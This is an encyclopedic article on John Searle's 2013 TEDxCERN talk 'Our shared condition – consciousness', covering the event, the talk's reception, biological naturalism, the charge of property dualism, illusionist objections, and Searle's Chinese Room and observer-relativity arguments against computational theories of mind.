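# John Searle's 2013 TEDxCERN talk on consciousness

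## The talk, its speaker and its reception

*Our shared condition – consciousness* is a 15-minute talk by the American philosopher John Searle. He gave it in May 2013 at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, and TED, an organisation that publishes short talks online, released it that July. Searle used "consciousness" in an everyday sense, to mean all our states of feeling, sentience or awareness, including dreams. He argued that it is a real biological phenomenon caused by the brain, that scientists can study it as they study digestion, and that it is not a computer program. He also said that the mind-body problem, one of the oldest in philosophy, has a simple solution. The problem is to explain how conscious states can exist in a physical world.

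Searle (1932–2025) joined the University of California, Berkeley, in 1959 and spent the rest of his career there. He made his name in the philosophy of language with *Speech Acts* (1969) and later wrote on the mind and on social institutions such as money. Outside philosophy he is known for the Chinese Room, a thought experiment meant to show that running a program is not enough for understanding. The news site Semafor headlined its report of his death *'Chinese room' philosopher John Searle dies* (2025). Berkeley stripped him of his emeritus status in 2019 after finding that he had violated its sexual harassment policies (Daily Nous, *John Searle (1932-2025)*, 2025).

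### The event and the two recordings

Searle gave the talk at CERN's first TEDx event, a day of talks that CERN organised independently under TED's name. CERN chose the theme "Multiplying Dimensions" and wanted to go beyond particle physics, so the speakers included the geneticist George Church on DNA and the historian Londa Schiebinger on gendered innovation, as well as Gian Giudice on the Higgs boson. Searle was the only philosopher in the announcement, and CERN's preview slides listed him first in the third and last session.

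About 600 people attended and more than 1,300 others watched the webcast, according to *TEDxCERN multiplies dimensions* in the particle physics magazine Symmetry. The article gives the date as 4 May. That looks like a mistake, because CERN's announcement and Open Culture's *John Searle Makes the Case for Studying Consciousness* (2013) both give 3 May, and the preview slides advertise the webcast for "Friday 3".

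There are two recordings of the talk. The TEDx upload, *Consciousness and the brain*, runs 15:51, and Searle starts speaking half a minute in. TED's edit, *Our shared condition*, runs 14:59 and leaves out about half a minute of the speech. One cut is a remark about an argument that Searle says used to give him a stomachache: science is objective, consciousness is subjective, therefore there cannot be a science of consciousness. In the upload, he adds that he loves this argument because it contains "a wonderful fallacy of ambiguity" over the concept of objectivity. TED's edit keeps the argument but omits this remark, so its viewers don't hear what is wrong with the argument until about ten minutes later.

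### The order of the talk

Searle opens *Our shared condition* by saying that scientists and philosophers have mostly neglected consciousness, and that those who took it up tended to say "the most appalling things". He considers it the most important aspect of our lives, because nothing can be important to us unless we are conscious. Music and science, he says, are no good to someone in a coma. When he first became interested in consciousness, he thought it was a straightforward problem in biology, so he went to the neurobiologists at the University of California, San Francisco, to find out how the brain produces it. They were impatient with him, and one, "a very famous neurobiologist", told him that in his discipline it was okay to be interested in consciousness, "but get tenure first".

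Searle's complaint about the neglect of consciousness is historically accurate, but it was already becoming outdated by 2013. *An Informal Internet Survey on the Current State of Consciousness Science* (2018) traces the exclusion to the behaviourists of the early twentieth century, who wanted to make psychology scientific by ridding it of notions such as attention, memory and consciousness. The same paper dates the organised study of consciousness to less than thirty years earlier. Seth, He and Hohwy (2015), launching the journal *Neuroscience of Consciousness* in *Editorial*, wrote that the field had flourished in the quarter-century since a paper by Francis Crick and Christof Koch revived it. Searle partly conceded this himself, remarking that "you might actually get tenure" by working on consciousness now. However, Bradford, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning consciousness science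 and U.S. funding agency priorities*, still report doubts about the field's validity, partly because it studies first-person experience, which is more or less the stomachache argument.

After the anecdote, Searle blames the hostility on both religious dualism and scientific materialism. He then gives what he calls his "one real message", that consciousness is a biological phenomenon like photosynthesis, digestion or mitosis, and that most, "though not all", of the hard problems about it disappear once people accept this.

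Next he lists four claims that he finds outrageous and promises to refute. In the longer recording he explains that he has time for only four of the worst:

1. Consciousness does not exist. It is an illusion, as sunsets are.
2. It may exist, but it is really something else, a computer program running in the brain.
3. The only thing that really exists is behaviour.
4. Consciousness may exist, but it cannot make any difference to the world.

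Before defining consciousness, Searle decides to raise his arm, and it goes up. He tells his audience that this is not like the weather in Geneva, with the arm going up some days and not others. He then gives a commonsense definition because, he says, nobody is ready for a scientific one. Next he presents his solution to the mind-body problem, which he elsewhere calls biological naturalism. It holds that processes in the brain cause conscious states, and that those states are higher-level features of the brain.

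In the middle of the talk, Searle lists several features of consciousness. In his account, consciousness is real and irreducible. Its states have a qualitative feel, so drinking beer feels different from doing your income tax. They are subjective, in the sense that they exist only when a human or animal experiences them. They also come together in a single unified field, and they cause behaviour.

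Searle does much of the refuting before he returns to his four claims, ten minutes in. By then he thinks he has answered the claim that consciousness is an illusion, because if it consciously seems to you that you are conscious, then you are. He has also explained how a conscious decision can raise an arm, by describing one event that is a conscious decision at one level and a series of neuron firings at another. He devotes well over two minutes to the program claim and gives two arguments, one about symbols and their meaning and one about whether computation exists apart from the people who interpret it. He then returns to the argument that there can be no science of consciousness, which he calls "a bad pun" on objectivity and subjectivity. Near the end, he discusses behaviourism for less than a minute and thinks it fails because feeling a pain is different from engaging in pain behaviour.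 He closes by asking science to give consciousness the same standing as any other biological phenomenon.

### The assumption that dualists and materialists share

Dualism is the view that mind and matter are different kinds of thing, or, in a weaker form, that mental properties are not physical. Materialism is the view that everything that exists is physical. Searle argues that both assume consciousness is not part of the physical world, and that their supporters only "like to think they're opposing each other". Most introductions to the subject present dualism and materialism as the two opposing views.

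In Searle's account, the dualist and the materialist share the premise that consciousness is not part of the physical world. The dualist, who is religious, adds that consciousness belongs to the soul and concludes that science cannot study it, because science deals with the physical world. The materialist adds that the physical world is all there is, and so consciousness either does not exist or must be something else.

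The four claims Searle calls outrageous fit this scheme fairly well. The claims that consciousness is an illusion, a program or a pattern of behaviour let a materialist explain it away. The fourth, that it has no effect on the world, appeals to people who accept that consciousness is spiritual and then wonder how anything spiritual could move an arm.

Searle denies the premise, which lets him reject both traditions. "Both materialism and dualism are false", he had written in an earlier paper that Stapp (2008) quotes in *Searle's "Dualism Revisited"*. In an interview with the Library of Congress (2015), he said that "We live in one world, not two or three or several" and that consciousness is a biological feature of certain organisms in it. Searle said that René Descartes, the seventeenth-century philosopher after whom dualism is usually named, could not see this because he thought that only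 a soul could be conscious and that the soul was not part of the physical world.

Materialists could fairly object that Searle's diagnosis, taken literally, misdescribes them. Many hold that a pain is a process in the brain, so they do not deny that pains belong to the physical world. The diagnosis is more accurate if the shared assumption is only that consciousness *as we experience it*, subjective and irreducible, could not be physical, so that anyone who wants to keep it in the physical world must first redescribe it as something else.

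Searle's books come closer to this version. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), he wrote that materialists act less from conviction than from "a terror of what are apparently the only alternatives" (quoted in Loftin, 2025, *John Searle*), meaning antiscientific views such as dualism. He ends the CERN talk with the same charge, saying that behaviourists made their mistake because they thought accepting irreducible consciousness meant giving up on 300 years of human progress.

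This is a claim about motives, and Searle supports it on stage only by inviting the audience to go back and read the literature. He may well be right about some of the people he has in mind. But a view that people hold out of fear can still be true, so the claim can't refute materialism by itself. It depends on Searle having a workable account of how something subjective can also be an ordinary feature of a brain.

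### Reception

TEDxCERN's *Review of Session Three*, published the same day as the talk, called it "enthralling" and noted Searle's swipe at Geneva's weather, as it had rained all day. The reviewer took Searle to be arguing that consciousness is "neither purely spiritual nor purely material". That is slightly inaccurate, since Searle placed consciousness in the brain, not halfway between spirit and matter.

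TED released its edit of the talk on 22 July 2013. Torgovnick (2013) introduced it on TED's blog in *4 talks on a strange phenomenon we all experience*, describing consciousness as a subject that makes scientists "huffy" and philosophers uncomfortable. Open Culture, a website for a general audience, found the talk a thought-provoking overview of Searle's conclusions. A sceptics' blog recommended it in *Consciousness & the Brain* to anyone curious about what consciousness is and is not. Trend Hunter's *John Searle's Consciousness Speech Compares Robots to People* (2013) concluded from the talk that artificial intelligence will never be conscious, which Searle did not say. The talk has had more than 1.5 million views on TED's website.

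Some of those viewers were probably students. Kent State University in Ohio lists *Our shared condition* among its learning videos. A set of class slides at the Universidad Complutense de Madrid, *Searle Filosofía y TED Talk*, follows the talk almost step by step, from the neglect of consciousness through the four claims and the five features to the bad pun. The slides omit both arguments about computation, so a class relying on them would learn about Searle's biological naturalism but very little about his criticism of the computer model of the mind.

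In July 2016 the American public broadcaster NPR based a segment of *TED Radio Hour* on the talk. It was part 4 of an episode called "What Makes Us ... Us" (NPR, 2016). RNZ's *What Makes Us ... Us* (2016), a listing from New Zealand's public radio, gives the full line-up: the biochemist Sam Sternberg, the psychologist Steven Pinker, the humorist Ze Frank and then Searle, whose segment is titled "Where Does Consciousness Come From?"

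A later edition included a new interview with Anil Seth, the neuroscientist who had co-written the 2015 journal editorial. Seth dates the interview to 2018 in *Watch & Listen*. NPR's *How Does Your Brain Construct Your Conscious Reality?* shows that it ran as part 4 and covered Seth's view that everything we perceive is informed guesswork by the brain. WBEZ's episode description, in *What Makes Us … Us*, lists Sternberg, Pinker and Frank as guests from the 2016 original but no longer includes Searle.

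Praise for the talk came mostly from its hosts at CERN and from websites for general audiences, while the direct objections came from people writing online. Two days after TED released the talk, the blogger mb21 (2013) called it great in *John Searle wrongs Computer Programs by denying them the Possibility for Consciousness*, and agreed with everything except its treatment of computer programs, where the blogger thought Searle's argument was circular.

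Scholarly criticism addresses Searle's books and papers. The philosopher Daniel Dennett reviewed *The Rediscovery of the Mind* in the *Journal of Philosophy* (*Review of Searle*, 1993) and called Searle's view of consciousness "highly idiosyncratic". Stapp, a physicist, responded to the paper "Dualism Revisited" and objected that some of Searle's presumptions conflict with contemporary science. Loftin, a Christian philosopher and dualist, also discusses the books. He welcomes Searle's attack on materialism but argues that Searle's insistence on irreducible experience makes him a property dualist, though Searle denies it.

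The talk condenses positions that Searle had been defending for decades, so objections to the arguments in his books usually apply to it too. In a book review, Searle had called some of his own views obvious and some of the philosopher David Chalmers's absurd. Chalmers replied in *Response to Searle* (1997) that "nothing about consciousness is obvious". That complaint fits the talk even better than the review. At CERN, Searle said that behaviourism is "refuted the moment you think about it" and that anybody who has thought about computers at all can see that the program view is wrong. Fifteen minutes left him little room to discuss opponents, but a listener could have gone home unaware that Dennett and Chalmers, who agree about very little in this area, both think Searle's simple solution is mistaken.

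## Consciousness as a biological phenomenon

In *Our shared condition*, Searle defines consciousness before he tries to explain it. He says it begins when you wake from a dreamless sleep and continues until you fall asleep again, die or otherwise become unconscious. He doesn't explain in the talk why a scientific definition has to wait, but he does in *Theory of Mind and Darwin's Legacy*, a longer 2013 paper that covers the same ground, which the US National Academy of Sciences reprinted in 2014.

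His example there is water. People could identify it as the clear, tasteless liquid that falls as rain and flows in rivers long before chemists found that it is H2O. Investigators start with an everyday definition so they know what to look for, and reach a scientific one at the end, when they know what it is. He writes that we are still in the "clear, colorless, tasteless liquid stage" with consciousness.

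Searle (1998), in *How to study consciousness scientifically*, distinguished consciousness, as commonly defined, from attention and self-consciousness. You can feel the shirt on your back without attending to it, and an animal could feel pain without thinking of itself as a self. He saw no use in worrying about whether snails are conscious until there is an adequate scientific account of consciousness.

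Searle's list of the features of consciousness differs slightly between the talk and the paper. In the talk, he begins with the claim that consciousness is real and irreducible. The paper's list omits this claim and adds intentionality, the philosophers' word for the way a belief or a fear is about something. He also says in the paper that the qualitative feel of consciousness, its subjectivity and its unity are one feature, which he had called "unified qualitative subjectivity" in *Consciousness* (2000). He holds that even thoughts have a feel, and says that thinking that two plus two is four feels different to him in French.

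Searle's definition is less neutral than the one for water, however. You can recognise rain without a theory about it, but he says in the talk that conscious states are "by definition subjective", existing only as someone experiences them. Some of his opponents deny that anything fits that description.

### Caused by the brain and a feature of it

According to biological naturalism, the brain causes conscious states, which are also higher-level features of the brain. Searle describes them as "realized in the brain". Araujo (2013) notes in *Searle's New Mystery, or, How Not to Solve the Problem of Consciousness* that the name "biological naturalism" dates from Searle's 1983 book *Intentionality*.

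Searle uses the liquidity of water to explain how the brain can cause consciousness when consciousness is itself only a state of the brain. No single molecule of H2O is liquid. Liquidity is a condition that many molecules are in together when they move in a certain way, not "an extra juice" that they squirt out. If they move differently, the water freezes. Similarly, a change in what the neurons do can make a conscious brain unconscious, as under a general anaesthetic.

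Searle points out in a 1998 article that many causes work at the same time as their effects, though we often think of a cause as coming first, as when a shot kills a man. Gravity, for example, acts on a table and makes it press on the floor at the same moment. So the movements of molecules can cause liquidity even though liquidity is a feature of those same molecules.

Searle thinks this settles the general question of how mind and brain are related. He has never claimed to know how neurons produce consciousness, and in 1998 he said finding out would be the most important scientific discovery of the era. His critics think his general account already hides the difficulty. If you knew how every molecule in a glass of water moves and attracts its neighbours, you could work out that the water will flow, and there is nothing more to being liquid. But nobody can work out from facts about neurons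 that a brain feels pain, or anything at all.

Chalmers made this objection to Searle in a 1997 exchange in The New York Review of Books. He argued that almost everything about the world follows logically from its physical structure, but that the presence of consciousness does not. He called Searle's claim that the brain causes consciousness "a statement of the problem, not a solution". The philosopher Colin McGinn similarly writes in *Searle on Mind and Brain* that combining neurons, no matter how many, does not seem to lead to thoughts and sensations, and that Searle's theory is "at best a place-holder".

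Searle discussed a version of this problem in his 1998 article, where he credited it to the philosopher Thomas Nagel and called it the most challenging of the article's nine objections. The objection is that when the heart contracts, blood must flow through the arteries, but nothing we know about neurons firing in the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain, makes it seem that the person *must* be in pain. Searle answered that we know brains cause consciousness, so we should investigate how they do it rather than doubt whether they can. He guessed that the sense of mystery would go away once there was a general theory, and compared the situation to electromagnetism, which Newtonian mechanics could not explain.

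In his 1997 answer to Chalmers, Searle made the bolder claim that from all the facts of nature, *including the laws*, you can derive that this brain must be conscious, just as you can derive that this pig can't fly. He also argued that if consciousness is a physical feature of brains, a world without it would not be physically the same as ours.

This shows that Chalmers cannot simply assume that consciousness lies outside the physical facts, but it doesn't justify the comparison with water. The laws that explain how molecules produce liquidity are ordinary laws about how matter moves, and none of them refers to liquidity. The laws that Searle needs would have to refer to consciousness, which makes them look much like the "bridging" laws that Chalmers says we must add. Liquidity shows how a feature of a whole can depend on its parts, but whether consciousness depends on neurons in the same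 way is still an open question.

### The charge of property dualism

Property dualists hold that there is only one kind of thing, but that some physical things, such as brains, also have non-physical properties. Because Searle says that consciousness is irreducible, many readers consider him a property dualist. Araujo thinks that biological naturalism splits nature into two very different kinds of biological phenomena and is therefore a form of dualism. Lyra, Mograbi and El-Hani (2016) reach much the same conclusion in *O Naturalismo Biológico de Searle e a Relação Mente-cérebro*, though they credit Searle with an important advance against the tradition that began with Descartes.

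In reply, Searle distinguishes two kinds of reduction. A phenomenon is *causally* reducible to another if the other fully explains its behaviour and it has no causal powers beyond the other's. It is *ontologically* reducible if it is nothing but the other. Usually the first kind of reduction leads to the second. Once physicists had explained heat by the motion of molecules, they could define heat as that motion and treat the feeling of warmth as a separate effect on us. With consciousness, the feeling is what we want to explain, so we can't set it aside. Searle concludes that consciousness is causally but not ontologically reducible to the brain.

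In *Why I am not a property dualist*, first published in 2002, Searle uses this distinction to answer the charge that he is a property dualist. He and the property dualist agree that consciousness is ontologically irreducible. The dualist infers that it must be something "over and above" the brain, which gives it off as a pot of boiling water gives off steam. Searle thinks this doesn't follow, because consciousness is a state of the brain. He also refuses to sort the world into mental and physical things, and asks which of the two the election results in Florida were.

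In *Making Sense of Biological Naturalism*, Hodges (2013) defends Searle. She argues that he and the property dualist mean different things by "irreducible", and that he is better understood as an unusual identity theorist. On her reading, each experience is a brain state, and its physical description has no priority over its mental one.

Searle explains the irreducibility of consciousness in two ways. In 1998 he wrote that the difference between heat and consciousness has to do with "our definitional practices" and not with facts in the world. If so, he is no dualist, but irreducibility is then a point about words and tells us little about consciousness. In 2002 he said that consciousness can't be reduced because it exists only as someone experiences it, whereas the firing of neurons doesn't depend on anyone's experience. That is a difference in the facts, and property dualists start from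 it. His refusal to call it dualism may be justified, but the definition of heat isn't enough to support it.

### Real, not an illusion

The first claim on Searle's list is that consciousness is an illusion, like a sunset, in which the sun seems to sink behind the mountains but doesn't. Searle argues that such an illusion requires a difference between how things consciously seem and how they are. The existence of consciousness allows no such difference, he says, because if it consciously seems to someone that they are conscious, then they are. He adds that if a team of neurobiologists told him he was only a cleverly constructed robot, he would not consider for a moment that they might be right.

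The argument covers only the *existence* of consciousness. In 1998 Searle accepted that we often make mistakes about our conscious states, and gave the example of people who feel pain in a limb they have lost.

Dennett thinks the mistake could go much deeper. In a 1995 exchange with Searle in The New York Review of Books, he proposed that a "fatally false intuition" lies behind the whole problem. This is the conviction that we know what we mean by *that feeling*, the inner quality of a pain that supposedly comes between the injury and our reactions to it. He held that scientists don't need to assume that such a quality exists, because they can treat people's reports of their experience as data to explain without assuming the reports are accurate.

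Searle answered that Dennett "denies the existence of the data". He had asked his readers to pinch their forearms, and he said a theory of consciousness has to explain what they felt. He rejected the idea that this was a conflict between intuitions. We can give up intuitions about space and time when physics refutes them, because space and time may differ from how they seem to us, but for conscious states "the appearance is the reality".

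Later illusionists, such as the philosopher Keith Frankish, reply that "seeming" need not be a conscious experience. When your pain seems to you to have an inner quality, your brain may only be representing it that way and making you judge and say that it has one. A brain could do that and be wrong. If this is possible, Searle's argument works only because he put the word "consciously" in front of "seems".

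Searle has a good answer to people who compare consciousness with sunsets, because a sunset is an illusion that someone consciously sees. He has no proof against Dennett or Frankish, and he came close to admitting this in 1995, when he wrote that arguments with premises and conclusions may never convince someone who denies consciousness. He could only remind readers of their own experience. Many people will find that enough, and illusionists still have to explain why the supposed mistake is so hard to give up.

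Behaviourists also tried to do without inner feelings. At CERN, Searle objected that feeling a pain is different from wincing. But as he acknowledges in the 2013 paper, behaviourists also appealed to dispositions, so they could say that someone who hides a pain is still disposed to wince. *When philosophical nuance matters* (Usher, Negro and colleagues, 2023) also distinguishes behaviourists who defined mental terms through behaviour from those who only wanted psychologists to study what they could observe publicly. The difference between pain and wincing is no objection to the second group. Patients with Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disease that can cause paralysis, are a better counterexample to the first group's view. As Searle told Chalmers, these patients may be fully conscious while behaving exactly like people who are unconscious. Usher and colleagues report wide agreement that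 behaviourism fails as an account of the mind.

### Subjective, yet open to science

The stomachache argument rests on the premises that science is objective and consciousness is subjective. Searle calls it a bad pun because "objective" and "subjective" each have two meanings. The epistemic sense applies to claims, and the ontological sense applies to how things exist. The examples in this table come from his 2013 paper.

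| | Objective | Subjective |
|---|---|---|
| **Claims** (epistemic) | Van Gogh died in France | Van Gogh was a better painter than Gauguin |
| **Things** (ontological) | Mountains, molecules | Pains, tickles, itches |

The argument that consciousness cannot be studied scientifically, because science is objective and consciousness is subjective, uses the two words in different senses. Science is objective because scientists look for claims they can settle regardless of anyone's opinion. Consciousness is subjective because a pain exists only if someone feels it. The argument needs to use both words in the same sense. If both describe claims, the second premise is false, since claims about consciousness can be matters of fact. Searle mentioned in 1998 that he had pains in his lower back, and whether he had them was a matter of fact, not taste. If both words describe things, the first premise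 says that science can study only what exists without being experienced, which assumes the conclusion.

This is probably the most successful argument in the talk. Searle points out that neurologists already study and treat pains. This removes one reason for thinking that a science of consciousness is impossible, but researchers still have to find out who is feeling what. He replied in 1998 that nobody can observe electrons or black holes either. That is true, but physicists have well-tested theories linking electrons to the readings on their instruments, while consciousness researchers are still trying to discover how brain activity is linked to experience. They have to rely on what people report, at least to begin with.

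A 2022 review by Anil Seth and a colleague listed 22 theories of consciousness based on the biology of the brain, and a broader count in 2024 found more than 200, according to PsyPost's *Consciousness remains a mystery after major theory showdown*. The Cogitate Consortium, an international group of researchers, tested two of the best known in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (2025), published in *Nature*. In global neuronal workspace theory, a perception becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it through a wide network that includes the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. In integrated information theory, consciousness depends on how much the parts of a system affect one another as a whole, and its supporters expect to find this mainly towards the back of the cortex.

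Supporters of both theories and neutral researchers registered the theories' conflicting predictions in advance. The team then showed clearly visible images to 256 people for varying lengths of time and recorded their brain activity with three methods. The online summary *Cogitate Consortium Results* reports that the researchers could tell which way an image was facing from activity at the back of the cortex, but did no better than chance with the prefrontal cortex. That counts against the workspace theory. They also failed to find the lasting synchronised activity at the back of the cortex that integrated information theory predicts. The Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics (2025), which led the study, lists Chalmers among the authors.

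The experiment supports Searle's claim that people can test theories of consciousness objectively, but it has a limitation that he described in the 2013 paper. He complained that researchers usually study people who are already conscious and ask what changes when they perceive something. He thought that perception only modifies an existing conscious field. If you wake up in a completely dark and unfamiliar room, you may be fully conscious while perceiving almost nothing. In his view, the main question is how the brain produces that field, and an experiment in which everyone is awake and looking at pictures doesn't answer it.

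### How a decision can move an arm

In the talk, Searle explains how he raises his arm by describing a sequence of neuron firings that ends with the release of acetylcholine, the chemical nerves use to make muscles contract. The paper gives this argument in more detail. His conscious intention causes his arm to rise, and anything that makes an arm rise in that way has to release acetylcholine where the nerves meet the muscle. Therefore, the intention must be a biochemical event.

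So one event has two descriptions. Searle compares it with a car engine, where you can describe an explosion driving a piston or individual hydrocarbon molecules oxidising.

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim objected in 1995 that the neural description seems to leave the mental one with nothing to do. Araujo summarises his criticism of Searle, which belongs to a more general argument known as the exclusion argument. Applied to the raised arm, it runs as follows:

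1. The neural events are enough by themselves to make the arm go up.
2. The arm does not have two separate causes, each of which would have been enough.
3. The conscious decision is distinct from the neural events.

It follows that the decision does not raise the arm. Searle accepts the first two premises and rejects the third, because he thinks there is only one event. In the 2002 paper he adds that the solidity of a piston has no causal powers beyond those of its molecules, but nobody concludes that solidity does nothing, since a piston has to be solid to work.

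However, Searle also says that neural processes *cause* conscious states. If the decision is the neural process, the process can't cause it, because nothing causes itself. If the decision is a further state that the process causes, Kim can ask again what it contributes. Sepetyi (2019), in *John Searle's Naturalism as a Hybrid (Property-Substance) Version of Naturalistic Psychophysical Dualism*, concludes that Searle's position hardly differs from the kind of property dualism in which consciousness has no effects.

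Searle's best defence is the piston, whose solidity depends on its molecules and also has real effects. But the example works because the solidity follows from how the molecules hold together. A conscious decision would get its powers from neurons in the same way only if its felt quality followed from the neural facts, and Chalmers objected to the liquidity comparison on the grounds that the felt quality does not follow from them. Searle's account of the raised arm therefore depends on the liquidity comparison being sound.

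In the 2013 paper, Searle also responds to an experimental challenge that he leaves out of the talk. In a 1983 study by Benjamin Libet and colleagues, brain activity called the readiness potential began a few hundred milliseconds before people were aware of deciding to move. Some scientists concluded that the brain decides before the conscious mind does. Searle cites a 2010 experiment in which the same activity appeared when people decided *not* to move, which weakens that conclusion. He also suggests that watching the clock used in these experiments produced the activity, and that it disappears without the clock. This goes too far, because researchers in the 1960s first recorded the readiness potential in people who moved when they liked, without watching a clock.

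The paper's title refers to Darwin because Searle wants consciousness to have a place in evolution too. He has often heard that consciousness can have no function, since we can imagine unconscious zombies that behave exactly as we do. He replies that we can also imagine birds with rocket engines, and this doesn't show that wings are useless. Animals like us find food and avoid danger by being conscious of them, and a single conscious field lets an animal bring together its perceptions, memories and desires. This is a reasonable answer about evolution, but it doesn't answer Chalmers, who uses an imagined world without consciousness to argue that the physical facts don't guarantee consciousness, whatever its function in our world.

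## Why he says consciousness is not a computer program

The second claim on Searle's list is that consciousness is a digital computer program running in the brain. Philosophers call this view computational functionalism. As Searle describes it, anyone who wants to create consciousness only needs to find the right program, and "any hardware will do" as long as it is rich and stable enough to carry the program.

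This fairly describes a view that the American philosopher Hilary Putnam put forward in the 1960s. *From Maps to Metabolism* (Bishop and Nasuto, 2026) retraces his reasoning. Machines made of very different materials can run the same program, and animals with very different bodies can be in the same mental state. Putnam thought the best explanation was that mental states are something like the states of a program. By 1988 he had turned against the view.

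Searle first used his argument about symbols against this view more than 30 years before the talk. He calls his other argument, about interpretation, "deeper".

### Symbols and their meaning

The argument about symbols goes like this in the talk:

1. A computer program consists of rules for manipulating symbols, usually 0s and 1s. It is purely syntactic.
2. A conscious mind has content as well as syntax. It has a semantics.
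3. Therefore, running a program is not enough for having a conscious mind.

The conclusion doesn't follow from these premises, because the definition of a thing can leave out features that the thing always has. A triangle is defined as a figure with three straight sides, which doesn't mention that its angles add up to 180 degrees. Meaning might come with the right syntax in the same way. Searle needs the further premise that syntax is not sufficient for semantics, which he leaves out at CERN. He states it in the 2013 paper, and *Peirce's revenge on the Chinese Room* (Loginov, Vasilyev and colleagues, 2026) lists it as a separate step in its version of the argument.

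Searle designed the Chinese Room, which he published in 1980, to support this premise. In this thought experiment, you know no Chinese and sit in a room with a rulebook. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. You match the shapes of the characters against the rulebook, copy out the characters it gives for the answer, and pass them back. The answers are so good that the people outside think they are writing to a Chinese speaker, but you don't understand a word. You have done what a computer does when it runs a program, so Searle concludes that running a program isn't enough for understanding.

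Other writers had told similar stories. In Anatoly Dneprov's *The Game*, thousands of mathematicians act as a computer and translate a sentence from Portuguese into Russian, without any of them knowing what they are doing. Loginov and colleagues think Searle's innovation was to put the reader inside the machine. Because you imagine being the person in the room, you don't have to guess whether that person understands Chinese.

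According to the best-known objection, the systems reply, you don't understand Chinese, but you are only one part of a system that also includes the rulebook and the room, and the whole system may understand it. Searle answered that paper and rules can't add understanding to a person who has none. He also asked his readers to suppose that you memorise the whole rulebook and work in your head. The whole system is then inside you, and you still don't understand Chinese.

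Loginov and colleagues offer a counterexample in which the chemicals that carry signals between a Chinese speaker's neurons stop working, and a tiny demon runs between the neurons, delivering every signal exactly as the chemicals would have. The speaker still understands Chinese, whether or not the demon does. So even if whoever runs a system doesn't understand Chinese, the whole system might. They suggest Searle could reply that the speaker sees, acts and remembers, while the room is connected to the world only through symbols. But if the room fails to understand only because it is cut off from the world, a program with the right connections might understand, which Searle always denied. Bishop and Nasuto recount that he held that a camera would only send more symbols into the room.

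Loginov and colleagues mainly object that the room probably couldn't keep up an ordinary conversation. People rely on pictures, timing and words such as "now" that refer to the situation they are in. The room will fail an unrestricted test if the person inside can't handle all this, but if Searle gives them what they need to do so, they will start to pick up some meaning. A defender could answer that pictures and clock readings can also arrive as strings of digits, which the person could process by following the rules without learning anything.

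The Chinese Room vividly illustrates that you can follow a program without understanding what it is about. It doesn't prove that nothing else in the situation understands, but the systems reply gives no positive reason to think something does. People who find it absurd that a memorised rulebook could create a second mind in your head will accept Searle's missing premise. Functionalists can accept that result and point out that a mass of neurons understanding Chinese also sounds absurd.

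The blogger mb21 called the argument in the talk circular because, if symbols get their meaning when a consciousness interprets them, saying that a program has no meaning of its own already assumes that it isn't conscious. This is a fair complaint about the talk, where Searle says only that "we know" human consciousness has something more than syntax. It is less fair to his argument as a whole, because the Chinese Room tries to give an independent reason for thinking that a program has no meaning of its own.

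### The deeper argument

Searle says that consciousness is a condition of the brain, as liquidity is a condition of water. The same blogger, mb21, objected that software is also a condition of a system, namely the state of the bits in the hardware. To answer this, Searle has to show that the state of the bits is not a condition of the hardware in the way that liquidity is a condition of water.

His deeper argument tries to do this by distinguishing observer-relative things from observer-independent ones. A piece of paper is money only because people treat it as money, but a mountain has its mass whatever anyone thinks. In the transcripts of the talk, Searle says that consciousness creates an "observer independent reality" of money, property, government and cocktail parties. He must have meant the opposite, because he then says that their existence is observer-relative. In the 2013 paper,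 Searle writes that consciousness creates all observer-relative phenomena but is not observer-relative itself.

The argument can then be set out as follows:

1. Consciousness is observer-independent.
2. Unless a conscious agent is carrying out the computation, a process is a computation only relative to a conscious agent who interprets it, or could interpret it, as one.
3. Therefore, consciousness cannot consist in the computation of a machine.

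In the talk, Searle uses his pocket calculator as an example. When he adds two and two in his head, he is adding no matter what anybody thinks. When he uses the calculator, the only thing happening in it independently of us is the behaviour of an electronic circuit, and "all the rest is interpreted by us". He doesn't mean that what a machine computes is a matter of opinion. In the 2013 paper he says it is an objective fact that he is writing with the program Word, but that "Word program" isn't the name of an electrical phenomenon.

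In *From Observer-Relativity to Assignment-Dependence*, Preston (2014) traces the argument to Searle's book *The Rediscovery of the Mind*. Searle started there from Alan Turing's definition of a computing machine, which works by printing and erasing symbols such as 0 and 1. A physical computer contains voltages that somebody can use as 0s and 1s, but not the symbols themselves. Searle concluded that syntax is not a physical feature like mass.

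This argument rejects an assumption of the Chinese Room argument. In 1980 Searle accepted that computers follow syntactic rules and denied only that this gives them meaning. By 1992 he no longer thought that a machine has even its syntax independently of us. As Preston points out, it follows that the claim that the brain is a digital computer lacks a clear sense, rather than being simply false. At CERN, Searle gives one argument straight after the other without mentioning that he had changed his mind.

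The exception in the second premise seems to leave a gap. If the right program did make a machine conscious, a conscious agent would be carrying out the computation, and by Searle's own rule the computation would no longer depend on us. Searle can reply that the program is supposed to *produce* the consciousness, so the machine has to be running it before there is any conscious agent to make it a computation. That is a good reply if the second premise is true, but most of the debate is about whether it is.

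### One circuit, two computations

The simplest case in its favour is a circuit that Bishop and Nasuto take from a 2013 paper by Spencer and colleagues. It has two inputs and one output, and the output is at 5 volts only when both inputs are. This circuit can be either an AND gate, which gives 1 only if both inputs are 1, or an OR gate, which gives 1 if at least one input is 1.

| Voltages (inputs → output) | If 5 volts means 1: AND | If 5 volts means 0: OR |
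|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| 0, 5 → 0 | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| 5, 0 → 0 | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| 5, 5 → 5 | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |

Nothing inside the circuit changes between the two readings. Bishop and Nasuto admit that more complex circuits can be read in fewer ways. For example, a full adder, which adds two binary digits and a carry, still adds correctly if you swap the meanings of the two voltages. But somebody still has to decide that the voltages stand for digits.

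Preston agrees with Searle that computation isn't intrinsic to machines, but thinks "observer-relative" is the wrong name for what the example shows. In Preston's view, whether a device is computing depends on whether someone, usually a designer, has assigned 0 and 1 to its states, not on whether anyone is watching it or what they think of it. Once someone has done so, there is an objective answer to what the device computes. Preston compares this to currency, which depends on what a central bank has done and not on what the person holding the note believes.

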